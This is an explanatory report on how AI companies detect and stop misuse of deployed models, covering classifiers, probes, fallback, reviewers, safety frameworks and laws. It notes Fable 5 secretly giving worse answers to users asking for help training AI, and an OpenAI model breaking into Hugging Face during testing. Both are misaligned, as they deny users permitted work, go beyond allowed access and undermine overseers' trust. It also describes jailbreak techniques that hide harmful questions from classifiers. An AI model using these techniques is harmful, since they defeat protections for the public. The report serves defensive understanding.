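# Shared safeguards against misuse of deployed AI models: classifiers, monitoring, testing and escalation across child safety, biological and cyber harms

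## What the shared system consists of and which harms it serves

Misuse of an AI model means deliberately using it to cause harm, as distinct from the model misbehaving on its own. Companies that offer models to the public, such as Anthropic (which makes Claude) and OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), defend against misuse with safeguards, which are any measures that make misuse harder, easier to detect or easier to stop. Examples include written rules, filters and investigators who look into suspicious accounts. The harms this report covers have little in common, but each company uses many of the same safeguards against them.

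### The harms

Three harms place the heaviest demands on the shared system. The first is child sexual exploitation, which includes producing child sexual abuse material (CSAM), grooming minors and writing sexual role-play about them. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) describes users who upload CSAM and ask the model to describe it in detail. The second is the development of biological and chemical weapons. The fear is that a model could help someone recreate a known agent or make a pathogen more dangerous. The third is cyberattack, meaning break-ins to computer systems, malicious software and data theft. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage operator who had AI agents rebuild malware whenever a security product detected it.

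The same system also handles fraud, influence operations and violence. Anthropic found that a China-based app studio had used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps. These personas talked with at least 25,000 users in two weeks. Influence operations hide who is behind a message, and Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) reports that state media outlets, propaganda offices and commercial firms used Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) covers users who may be planning shootings, bombings or attacks on officials.

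### One request, layer by layer

Anthropic's August 2025 post *Building safeguards for Claude* describes the layers of safeguards that can apply when a user asks Claude, for example, to look for weaknesses in a website's login page.

The shared system starts with a usage policy, which Anthropic's Safeguards team writes and tests with outside specialists in fields such as terrorism and child safety. The specialists name their concerns, the team gives the model difficult prompts, and the results shape the policy, the training and the detection systems. The current *Usage Policy* covers children, weapons, hacking, fraud and deceptive campaigns in one document. It forbids users to search for vulnerabilities without the system owner's permission, but allows this on systems they own or are authorized to test. Whether the login-page request breaks the rules therefore depends on whether the user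 owns the system or has permission to test it, which may not be clear from the request. The request is dual-use, meaning that it can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. Many biology requests are also dual-use, since knowledge of how a virus adapts to a new host helps both vaccine designers and weapon makers.

The next safeguard is the model's own training. The Safeguards team works with the staff who shape Claude's behaviour in the later stages of training (fine-tuning), so that the model learns to decline requests for malicious code or fraudulent content but still discuss sensitive subjects with care. OpenAI similarly trains ChatGPT to answer historical or factual questions about violence while leaving out operational detail that would help someone carry it out.

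Trained refusals are known to be vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to give answers its safeguards should have stopped, for instance by wrapping the request in a story or a false claim of authority. The most worrying kind is the universal jailbreak, which works for a whole class of harmful requests. Someone who has one can keep asking questions until a project is complete.

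For this reason Anthropic adds classifiers. A classifier is an automated system that reads a request or an answer and scores how likely it is to break a given rule. Anthropic's classifiers are Claude models, either prompted or fine-tuned for the job, and the company can run several at once on the same conversation, each checking for a different harm. Some read what the user sends and others read what the model produces, so if a user disguises a harmful question, the answer may still reveal it. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes an input classifier and an output classifier for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, trained on synthetic examples of harmful and harmless exchanges. Input classifiers can act before the model answers, so the order of the layers is logical and only roughly chronological.

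If a classifier flags the login-page request as a possible attempt to build malware, Anthropic can automatically add instructions to the system prompt, the standing text that guides the model's answers, to steer the response. In a narrow set of cases, it stops the answer entirely. On Anthropic's own products, software also compares a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of each uploaded image with databases of known CSAM. OpenAI uses similar tools. Its *Transparency & content moderation* lists classifiers, hash matching, blocklists and reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before giving a result. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) adds that its classifiers assess text, images and audio in real time.

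A false positive is a harmless request or account that a safeguard flags or blocks. Anthropic tells users that being blocked does not by itself indicate a violation. The share of flags that are false depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all traffic that is harmful in a given category. For example, a hypothetical classifier might catch 99 per cent of harmful conversations and wrongly flag one harmless conversation in a thousand. If one conversation in a hundred is harmful, about 91 per cent of its flags are correct. If one in 100,000 is harmful, only about 1 per cent of the same classifier's flags are correct, because in ten million conversations it would catch 99 of the 100 harmful ones and wrongly flag about 10,000 harmless ones.

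The conversation may then go into a log, and much of the later work depends on that log. Some business customers have zero data retention (ZDR), which means the provider keeps no prompts or answers after processing a request. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a system for these customers that keeps the records in cloud infrastructure under the customer's control and checks them for misuse. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that the system entered public beta in November 2026.

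A log lets a company examine an account as a whole. The login-page user, for example, may have asked about forty different websites in one night. Anthropic uses hierarchical summarisation, in which software summarises each interaction and then analyses the summaries together, to find conduct that looks like a violation only in aggregate. In one such case from 2026, a Moscow procurement manager used Claude to obtain goods with both military and civilian uses through intermediaries in China and Hong Kong. Each request (a price enquiry, a tender document, a supplier search) looked mundane on its own to Anthropic's investigators. OpenAI works on the same principle. Its threat report, quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse*, describes a focus on "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions".

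Human reviewers then assess the flagged exchanges. According to OpenAI, its trained reviewers read the exchange, the conversation around it and any relevant behaviour over time. They then judge whether it breaks the rules or points to an act of violence, pass it on for closer review, or dismiss it. An older Anthropic statement, *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, describes staff who decide edge cases and regularly audit the classifiers. Under Anthropic's newer arrangement for business customers, however, its employees do not review the conversations, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

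Reviewers can uncover information that a classifier cannot detect. In May 2026 a biological classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible. The work was planned for a military research institute, and Anthropic investigated further even though the block had worked. It found a platform that served dozens of life-science researchers in countries where the company does not offer Claude.

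The process ends in a penalty, a report or no action. Anthropic may warn users, or throttle, limit, suspend or terminate their access. OpenAI weighs legal requirements, severity and repetition, and users can appeal. The outcome depends heavily on the type of harm. According to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, the company typically warns the user or blocks the response, and bans accounts only in very limited circumstances. For CSAM, OpenAI bans the account immediately and reports the user to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US body that receives such reports. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to other people.

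Banning accounts may not keep an operator out for long. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the chikungunya platform, the operator regained access within days. Much of an investigation's lasting value comes from how the company uses the findings, and Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes how investigators turn them into changes to classifiers, policies and products.

Red-teaming, which means authorised attempts to break safeguards in order to find their weaknesses, tests the whole chain. Some of the testers come from government. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes its work with the American and British institutes that evaluate AI models. Anthropic also pays outsiders who report universal jailbreaks. Testing can change a product before release. When Anthropic's staff found that a tool for operating a computer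 could help spammers, they built new detection methods and a way to switch the tool off for suspicious accounts.

### Why companies share the machinery

A question about a login page, a chemistry student's homework and a message from a groomer all come through the same interface, and the company can tell them apart only by reading them. Once it has built a system to capture text, score it, store it and act on an account, extending that system to another harm takes far less work than building a second one.

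Computing power is also limited. Anthropic's classifiers have to process trillions of tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) while keeping both computing use and enforcement against benign content low. The CBRN classifiers alone added what Anthropic called "moderate compute overhead". Each additional classifier uses more computing power, so a company that wants to screen for ten harms has a strong reason to build classifiers that share components.

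Staff time is the tightest constraint, at least for rare harms. Anthropic's Safeguards team includes specialists in policy, enforcement, data science, threat intelligence and engineering. A reviewer who spends an hour on a false alarm about malware has one less hour for cases of other harms, unless the company keeps separate staff for each harm and accepts that some will be idle while others fall behind.

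Some attackers work across more than one category of harm. Anthropic describes a French-speaking operator who harvested login credentials from 1.8 million Android apps and also ran a shop for stolen payment cards, combining cybercrime and fraud. The overlap is even wider in how attackers get access. Resellers who pass other people's requests through proxy accounts provided access for virus research, the dating-app fraud and attempts to copy Claude's abilities into rival models. One such relay served more than a dozen unrelated customers, including a user who had Claude draft a grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. A team that monitored only for biological misuse would see just that one customer. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable and states that they are not typical, so they show that attackers cross categories but not how often.

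The overlap also has a disadvantage for the defender, because a gap in a shared safeguard affects every harm it covers. For example, a relay that hides the identity of a fraudster will also hide the identity of a virologist misusing the model.

### Four properties that set the harms apart

Automation can finish less of the work when a harm is rare. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its cyber rules between March 2025 and March 2026. For biology, its September 2026 report presents five cases from about eight months. A 30-day sweep of biology-related activity linked to adversarial state institutions found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Neither set of figures is a base rate, because bans count only the misuse a company has caught and case studies cover only what it has chosen to publish. Still, the gap suggests that reviewers of biological flags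 will have to look through many more innocent conversations for each serious one than reviewers of cyber flags will.

The damage from a single success can also vary greatly between types of misuse. In dating fraud, the damage grows with the number of victims, so a company that shuts down an operation after a week still prevents later harm. A single intrusion can do great damage, as when the Russian operator took more than 300,000 national identity records from one government authority in North Africa. With a biological weapon, one complete and correct answer in the wrong hands could be enough for a catastrophe, and detecting it the next day may be too late. The case for blocking answers before they appear, and for tolerating more false positives, is therefore much stronger in biology than in fraud. CSAM differs from all of these because the harm to a child does not depend on scale and a single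 image is already a crime.

Legitimate demand for the same content varies just as much. Nobody has a legitimate reason to ask a chatbot for CSAM, and Anthropic forbids sexualising minors even in fiction and role-play. But security professionals ask every day for the same help an attacker would want. Research on some toxins could yield either painkillers or poisons, and Anthropic concluded that a classifier cannot allow the benefit while preventing the harm, because it cannot reliably identify the user's intent. Anthropic favours verified access, which means looser safeguards for users whose identity and purpose it has checked, and runs such programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences.

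Lastly, the law leaves companies much less discretion over CSAM than over the other harms. US federal law requires providers that obtain apparent CSAM to report it, as ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, an entry by a service that monitors company policies, mentions in passing. By contrast, OpenAI uses its own criteria to decide whether to refer a threat of violence to the police. Possessing or creating CSAM is also illegal in the United States, and according to OpenAI this makes it illegal to red-team a model with such material, even simulated. A company therefore cannot ask outside experts to spend weeks trying to extract abuse images from its model, as it can with weapons information.

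## How company policies, safety frameworks and laws sort the harms

Two kinds of company document govern the shared system. A usage policy prohibits certain conduct on every model the company offers, however weak. A frontier safety framework sets requirements based on what a model can do. The company tests its most advanced models for dangerous abilities, and if a model reaches a level of dangerous ability called a capability threshold, the company has to strengthen its safeguards. The company enforces both documents through the same classifiers, reviewers and account bans. For example, a user who asks for help making a nerve agent breaks the usage policy on any model, and the framework determines how hard that model's safeguards must be to bypass.

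### Usage policies

Anthropic staff use what the company calls a Unified Harm Framework to write its Usage Policy and decide how to enforce it. They consider a possible misuse along five dimensions: physical, psychological, economic, societal and individual autonomy. They also consider how likely the misuse is and how large its scale could be. A dating scam, for example, does mainly economic and psychological harm, while a network of fabricated news sites does mainly societal harm.

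Anthropic describes the framework as a lens, not a formal grading system, so it gives no score for ranking the scam against the news sites. This makes it easy to apply to new kinds of misuse, but it relies heavily on staff judgement, and outsiders cannot check whether staff have treated two harms consistently.

### Capability thresholds

Anthropic (2026) calls its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) a voluntary framework for mitigating catastrophic risks. The company rewrote it in February 2026 and now publishes safety goals and regular reports on the risk from its deployed models. Version 3.3, which took effect on 26 May 2026, revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons (Anthropic, 2026).

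Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the two chemical and biological thresholds. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Fable and Mythos are the same model, with stricter safeguards on Fable and looser ones on Mythos. Anthropic judged that this model has CB-1 capabilities and, with some uncertainty, that it falls short of CB-2.

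OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to speed up AI research. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical:

- **Biology and chemistry.** A model reaches High if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. A model that can complete the whole process of engineering or making a threat without human intervention, once connected to the right equipment, also counts as Critical.
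- **Cybersecurity.** A model reaches High if it removes a bottleneck that limits the scale of attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also does so if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

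OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it must also have them during development, and the framework commits OpenAI to halting further development until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard.

OpenAI's High threshold in biology and Anthropic's CB-1 describe nearly the same ability, but the companies' upper thresholds differ. Anthropic's requires a model that can replace a rare expert, while a model can also meet OpenAI's by only extending what an expert can do. Under these wordings, a model that helped leading virologists but could not replace them might be Critical at OpenAI and below CB-2 at Anthropic. OpenAI also sets thresholds for cyber, as it does for biology, whereas Anthropic's system card reports cyber separately from the RSP evaluations.

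Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold takes judgement as well as measurement. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with new laws, OpenAI first runs automated tests of abilities that stand in for the dangerous one. Some of these tests can help rule out that a model has reached the threshold, but a high score does not prove that it has. OpenAI then looks at other evidence, such as expert red-teaming and outside evaluations. It has sometimes treated a model as over the threshold because the company could not rule out that it was.

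OpenAI's framework is changing. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI considered the framework, most of which dates from 2023, unfit for the systems it was now building. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the existing thresholds when it announced that Astra was the first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. These reviews are largely a response to an unreleased OpenAI model that broke into the AI company Hugging Face during testing, so they address misbehavior by models at least as much as misuse by users.

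Google's Frontier Safety Framework follows the same pattern, with thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. In the September 2025 version, the levels for misuse covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

The frameworks define dangerous abilities more precisely than the safeguards those abilities require. The *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, found that its members' frameworks list general safeguards, such as training models to refuse and monitoring inputs and outputs, without specifying which suit biological risks or how. Only refusal training and automated monitoring appeared in every member's framework. Some also mentioned removing dangerous biological content from the training data. The Forum classed identity checks on users as experimental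 or proposed. Practice has since become more specific. For example, Anthropic now gives vetted life scientists access to Mythos 5.1 with looser biological safeguards. Still, a framework that names only general techniques gives outsiders little basis for judging whether a company has chosen the right ones for biology.

### Why child safety has no threshold

Companies address child sexual exploitation through their usage policies. It is not among the categories that OpenAI tracks or researches under its framework, and Anthropic's RSP evaluations do not cover it. The main reason is that a capability threshold would serve no purpose, because writing a grooming message or a sexual story about a child takes no scientific skill and models far weaker than today's can already do both.

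Child sexual exploitation also seems to fall outside OpenAI's criteria for tracking a risk, although OpenAI does not itself apply them to child safety. A risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (beyond what people could do with the tools of 2021) and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Child sexual exploitation is clearly plausible, and some of the damage to a victim may be permanent, but offenders groomed children and shared abuse images long before 2021. Made-to-order synthetic images are arguably new in their scale and cost, which the "net new" criterion takes into account. The definition of severe harm would still be an obstacle, because it requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries.

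A rule with no threshold applies to every model every day, so companies need reviewers and investigators permanently on duty. A threshold creates a surge of work before each major release, and much of that work requires biologists or security specialists who can judge what the new model can do.

How a harm is sorted also affects the evidence that companies collect. For child exploitation, Anthropic tests whether Claude follows the Usage Policy. The tests include clear violations, ambiguous situations and long conversations. Claude models grade the answers, and people check the grades. For cyber and weapons, Anthropic works with governments and private companies to measure uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with the model than without it. An uplift test for child exploitation would reveal little, because the harm does not depend on the model adding expertise.

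Publication commitments also differ by harm. Under the RSP, Anthropic commits to evaluating its models against catastrophic thresholds and publishing the findings. This commitment does not cover harms without a threshold. Anthropic does publish child safety evaluations, but gives them much less space than the catastrophic-risk evaluations.

### Three harms in one system card

The system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has about 16 pages on biological and chemical evaluations, about 14 on cyber and about two on child safety. Page counts are a crude measure of effort, because a refusal test takes less explaining than a biological design experiment, and the card also has general tests of harmful requests across the Usage Policy. But the three parts also differ in what they measure.

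The biology section covers evaluations of the model's ability, some run by people and others automated, including tasks in designing RNA sequences and predicting whether altered virus shells will package properly. Anthropic uses the results to make a judgement about CB-1 and CB-2, which guides its choice of safeguards. For Fable 5.1, it kept the previous version's biological safeguards.

The cyber chapter covers the model's abilities, which harmful requests its safeguards catch, and how well those safeguards withstand attempts to break them. Anthropic found that the model had the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any it had released. Anthropic also acknowledges that its cyber classifiers will continue to block some harmless work.

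Child safety comes under "Safeguards and harmlessness", a chapter about the model's behaviour that also covers self-harm, eating disorders and political bias. Results on the chapter's standard safety tests were mixed. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, though the safety instructions on Anthropic's website improved its handling of them. These results cover harmful requests in general, so they do not show how the model performed on child safety alone.

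The products follow the same division. Mythos 5.1 relaxes its biology safeguards for vetted users and will soon relax its cybersecurity safeguards for them too, but it does not relax its child safety safeguards.

### What the new laws cover

California and the European Union now regulate part of what these frameworks cover. California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier AI Act) deals with catastrophic risks. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out how developers can meet their duties on systemic risks under the EU AI Act. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy both, and Anthropic has a similar Frontier Compliance Framework.

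OpenAI's document covers four categories of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model. It includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. That death threshold is far below the thousands of deaths in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. But OpenAI says the older framework "remains the foundation", and the upper two of the new document's three tiers for biology and cyber reuse much of the wording of the framework's High and Critical levels. OpenAI has largely used its existing thresholds to meet the new legal duties.

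OpenAI's Preparedness Framework once included thresholds for persuasion, but the company removed them in 2025. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* instead assigned persuasion to the company's rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found the reasoning "entirely unpersuasive". He accepted that persuasion often needs a response from society as a whole, but argued that this did not excuse OpenAI from dealing with it. He noted that the old Critical threshold had described a model able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief.

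OpenAI then brought manipulation back in the document it wrote for the new laws. The company still calls its approach exploratory and has set no working tiers. It believes monitoring after release may address the risk better than testing beforehand. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 before release, using simulated influence campaigns. A version of the model trained without safeguards scored in the range associated with Anthropic's "Tier 2" threshold for manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared to have reached its ceiling and the targets were simulated people. OpenAI's preference for monitoring is therefore understandable, but the first evidence of a problem may then come from a real campaign.

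None of the four categories covers child sexual abuse, ordinary fraud or an attack by one person on another. Other laws still apply to those harms, including the US duty to report apparent CSAM. The threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion also applies to a single incident, so a scam that takes small sums from thousands of people would not reach it.

| Harm | What triggers safeguards | Specific legal basis | Capability threshold | Legitimate users of similar help |
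|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child sexual exploitation | Breach of the usage policy, on any model | US duty to report; possession is itself a crime | None | None |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Breach of the usage policy; stronger safeguards above a threshold | EU Code and SB 53 | Anthropic: CB-1 and CB-2. OpenAI: High and Critical | Vaccine and drug researchers |
| Cyberattack | Breach of the usage policy; stronger safeguards above a threshold | EU Code and SB 53 | OpenAI: High and Critical. Anthropic: reported outside the RSP evaluations | Security professionals |
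| Influence operations | Breach of the usage policy, found mainly by monitoring | EU Code | Anthropic: a tier for manipulation. OpenAI: still exploratory | Advertisers and public information campaigns |
| Fraud | Breach of the usage policy | General fraud law | None | Businesses writing to customers |

### Whether thresholds draw attention from everyday harms

One objection to capability frameworks is that they divert money and specialists from daily abuse to catastrophes that have not happened. Some of the companies' choices fit this description. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records a project to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks that could match the hundreds of outsiders in its reward programme. The company limited the goal to classifiers for chemical and biological weapons, and reported in October 2026 that it had succeeded. Constantin reported that OpenAI's new monitoring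 for dangerous behaviour by its most capable models adds roughly 20 per cent to computing costs, which leaves less computing power for other uses.

OpenAI says in a footnote to the Preparedness Framework that its safeguards also address many harms below the "severe" level. It says it set that bar high so that the gravest risks get attention in proportion to their size. There is a good argument for this, because everyday enforcement tends to follow the number of cases, and a team that set its priorities that way would rarely get to biological weapons. Usage policies can also lead a company to change a product before release without any threshold, as with the spam protections in Anthropic's computer-use tool.

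The reply answers the charge that everyday harms go unguarded, but without figures on staff and spending for each harm, it does not show that companies have the balance right. The objection is also stronger for fraud than for child safety. Neither has a threshold, but criminal law and mandatory reporting put outside pressure on companies to address child safety. Fraud has no comparable reporting duty in these frameworks, so the effort it receives depends much more on what each company chooses to spend.

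## Classifiers that screen requests and answers as they happen

Classifiers are software that recognises forbidden requests while the user is waiting for an answer. Without such software, usage policies and capability thresholds would not affect the conversation. Classifiers have to check every message quickly and with little computation, and their design determines how well they catch each harm and how many harmless users they obstruct.

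### What a classifier reads

A classifier can read the user's prompt, the model's answer, both together, or the numbers that the model computes internally as it works.

Users can get past a classifier that reads only the prompt by disguising their request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who scattered the pieces of a harmful question through a harmless-looking computer program and told the model to reassemble them, so the whole question never appeared in the prompt. A classifier that reads only the answer avoids this problem, but attackers can disguise the answer too. They told the model to replace the names of dangerous chemicals with innocent ones, such as food flavourings, and the answer looked harmless without the prompt.

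Such disguises also make the model less useful to the attacker. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two of them to Claude Opus 4, its score on a set of hard science questions fell from 74.2 per cent to 49 per cent with one and 32.3 per cent with the other. This did little to reassure the researchers, because the gap between the two results suggests that attackers could find disguises that weaken the model less.

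Anthropic therefore built a classifier for the whole exchange. It scores the prompt, then the answer in small batches as the model writes it, each time with the full conversation as context. In tests with human attackers, it let through about half as many serious jailbreaks per attempt as separate input and output classifiers, but it cost about 50 per cent more to run because a larger model had to read the answers.

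Reading the guarded model's internal state takes much less computation than running a separate classifier. As a language model processes each token, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of harm. The guarded model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, the researchers estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

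When a model works as an agent, using tools to carry out a task in many steps, much of what it reads does not come from the user. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the checks on Claude Opus 5 also cover memory, files, search results and connected tools, and that any of these can trigger a safeguard. This makes it harder to hide a harmful request in a document, but a user who means no harm may also trigger a safeguard because of what a file contains.

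### From a score to a consequence

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*) built one of Anthropic's input classifiers by putting the user's prompt into a template that describes the task and fine-tuning a model to predict the next token, which is the verdict. The probability of a "harmful" verdict can serve as a score. The company chooses a threshold, and the system acts on any score above it.

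Output classifiers have a harder task, because chat products show the answer while the model is still writing it. Anthropic's version estimates after every token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the score passes the threshold, the answer stops, but the user has already seen the text up to that point. During testing of the first version, a programming error in the surrounding software let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

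Besides steering or stopping the answer, the system can respond to a high score by flagging the exchange for later review, which the user does not notice, or by passing the request to a weaker model. A company can set a lower threshold for the milder measures because a false alarm disrupts the user less. The system might therefore log a borderline question about malware but block only a clear request to write it.

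Passing a flagged request to a weaker model is called fallback. Anthropic made it the standard response for Claude Fable 5, which it launched in June 2026. When one of the new classifiers flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user received a notice. Anthropic argued that an answer from Opus was much better for the user than a refusal from Fable. According to Anthropic, fallback is automatic in the apps. Developers who connect their own software to the model have the request blocked and receive a reason by default, but they can choose to have a weaker model answer instead.

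Fallback only works for harms that depend on how capable the model is. Opus 4.8 can answer a student's biology question but would give a weapon maker less help than Fable could. Much weaker models can write sexual content about children, so fallback would not prevent that harm and the system has to refuse.

Users also react badly to safeguards that act without telling them. Fable 5 at first gave deliberately worse answers to people who asked for help training advanced AI models, and did not tell them. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes an intense backlash, after which Anthropic quickly switched to visible fallback. Secrecy gives attackers less information about where the boundary lies, but it also leaves ordinary users unable to tell whether a safeguard caused a bad answer.

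### Separate classifiers, general moderation models and policy readers

Anthropic mostly trains a separate classifier for each kind of harm. The new ones for Fable 5 cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, work on frontier AI development, and distillation (training a rival model on another model's answers to copy its abilities). Separate classifiers let the company revise one without changing the others. For example, in August 2026, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a retrained biology classifier, and the cyber classifier did not have to change.

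Engineers can still build these classifiers from the same base model, generate training data with the same software, reuse the same harmless conversations and disguise the examples with the same known jailbreaks. The software that stops or reroutes an answer is also the same for every harm. But each new harm needs its own written rules, experts to check them, fresh examples, a training run and a threshold. If the company uses probes, it also has to retrain them for each new model, because a probe's weights apply to the activations of one particular model.

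Other developers, such as Meta with Llama Guard 4, train one general moderation model that chooses from a list of labels. Llama Guard 4's categories, which *CourtGuard* (2026) reproduces, include non-violent crimes, sexual crimes, sexual exploitation of children, hateful content and explicit sexual content. OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a service that checks text or images sent by developers, returns a score for each category on a fixed list. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a moderation model from the Chinese company Alibaba that uses one template to judge the user's last message and another to judge the assistant's last answer. In both cases it gives a safety verdict and then names any categories that apply.

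A general model uses almost all of the same parts for every harm and checks a message for all of them in one pass, so adding categories hardly increases the computation needed. To add a category properly, however, the developer has to collect labelled examples, retrain the whole model and check that it still handles the old categories well. The labels also have to be broad enough to suit many customers. "Non-violent crimes" is a workable label for a discussion forum, but it does not show whether someone asking to scan a website for weaknesses has permission. General models are therefore better suited to hateful or sexual content, where many services want roughly the same rule, than to advanced biology or cybersecurity.

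A reasoning model can instead read the policy when it judges the content. OpenAI released one, gpt-oss-safeguard, in 2025. It is open-weight, so anyone can download and run it. *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (2026) lists versions with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters (the learned numbers that make up a model). A company supplies its own policy along with the content to check. The model writes out its reasoning before giving a final answer and, according to *CourtGuard*, keeps the two in separate parts of its output. *GSPR* (2025) describes a similar model trained to work through every policy on a list before choosing a label.

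With this design, a company may be able to cover a new harm just by writing a new page of text. If it discovered an unfamiliar kind of fraud in the morning, it could have a rule running by the afternoon, whereas a trained classifier would need new examples first. Human reviewers can also check the model's written reasoning. But producing that reasoning before each verdict takes time and computing power for every message. The model also has to apply rules it may never have been trained on to prompts that attackers have designed to confuse it. The company still needs test cases to find out whether the new rule works.

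Sharma and colleagues provide some evidence on how much training helps. They compared their trained classifiers with a general Claude model that was prompted rather than trained for the task, either with step-by-step reasoning or with 32 worked examples. The trained classifiers blocked the most jailbreaks, added the fewest refusals and cost the least. They were cheaper partly because the researchers could train a smaller model to do the job. The comparison predates gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI built specifically for moderation, so the gap may now be narrower.

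Companies can combine these designs. OpenAI checks for biological misuse in two steps. A fast classifier first picks out conversations about biology, and a system that uses more compute then examines only those. A policy reader could do that second job for many harms, since it would handle only a small share of the traffic.

### Training a classifier from written rules

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are named after their "constitution", a list of plain-language rules describing which content to allow and which to block. The rules on chemical weapons, for example, block content about buying and purifying restricted chemicals but allow explanations of high-school chemistry and lists of common medicines. Without the rules on allowed content, the classifier would tend to flag any mention of chemistry.

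The researchers turn these rules into training data in several steps:

1. A "helpful-only" model, which has had no training to refuse harmful requests, writes questions that cover every category in the constitution.
2. The same model writes both harmful and harmless answers to each question, and another model removes any accidental refusals.
3. Software rewrites the examples in many forms. It translates and paraphrases them, and wraps them in known jailbreaks.
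4. A model that has read descriptions of known jailbreaks invents new attacks, including some that run over several messages.
5. The researchers add a large pool of harmless questions and fine-tune the input and output classifiers on the whole collection.

This method needs no real examples of misuse, which is a great advantage when screening for biological weapons, where real examples are rare and dangerous to collect. The method is much harder to use for CSAM, which is illegal to create.

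The output classifier needs a further adjustment during training because it has to judge a complete answer from its opening words, and a harmful answer often starts harmlessly. At first the researchers reward correct predictions at every token, which keeps training stable. They then gradually switch to judging the classifier by the highest score it has given so far. This matches deployment, where one high score ends the answer and a later low score cannot restore it.

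The researchers tried many combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives. One limit allowed the system to wrongly block at most an extra 0.5 per cent of harmless questions from a public collection of multi-turn chatbot conversations. The thresholds therefore depend on a judgement about how much inconvenience is acceptable, as well as on measured accuracy.

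In the first version, Anthropic put robustness (resistance to attack) far above convenience. It covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and testers could not find a universal jailbreak in more than 3,000 hours. But it refused about 44 per cent of the traffic on Claude's website, so Anthropic could not have offered it to the public.

In a sample of the testers' prompts, about 16 per cent of the attacks succeeded against a model with no safety training. Training the model to refuse lowered this only to about 14 per cent. The input classifier brought it down to 2 per cent, and the output classifier to 0.5 per cent. Even the rate without safeguards is low, probably because the testers had reworded their questions so heavily to get past the classifiers that the answers were of little use.

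The researchers then built a more practical version to guard against chemical weapons misuse. They expanded the list of harmless content, reset the thresholds and used a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The classifiers cut the success rate of a new set of automated attacks from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary of the research. They increased computing costs by 23.7 per cent. They also raised the share of refused conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 in the test sample of 5,000. This increase was not statistically significant, though the effect was more noticeable for questions about chemistry.

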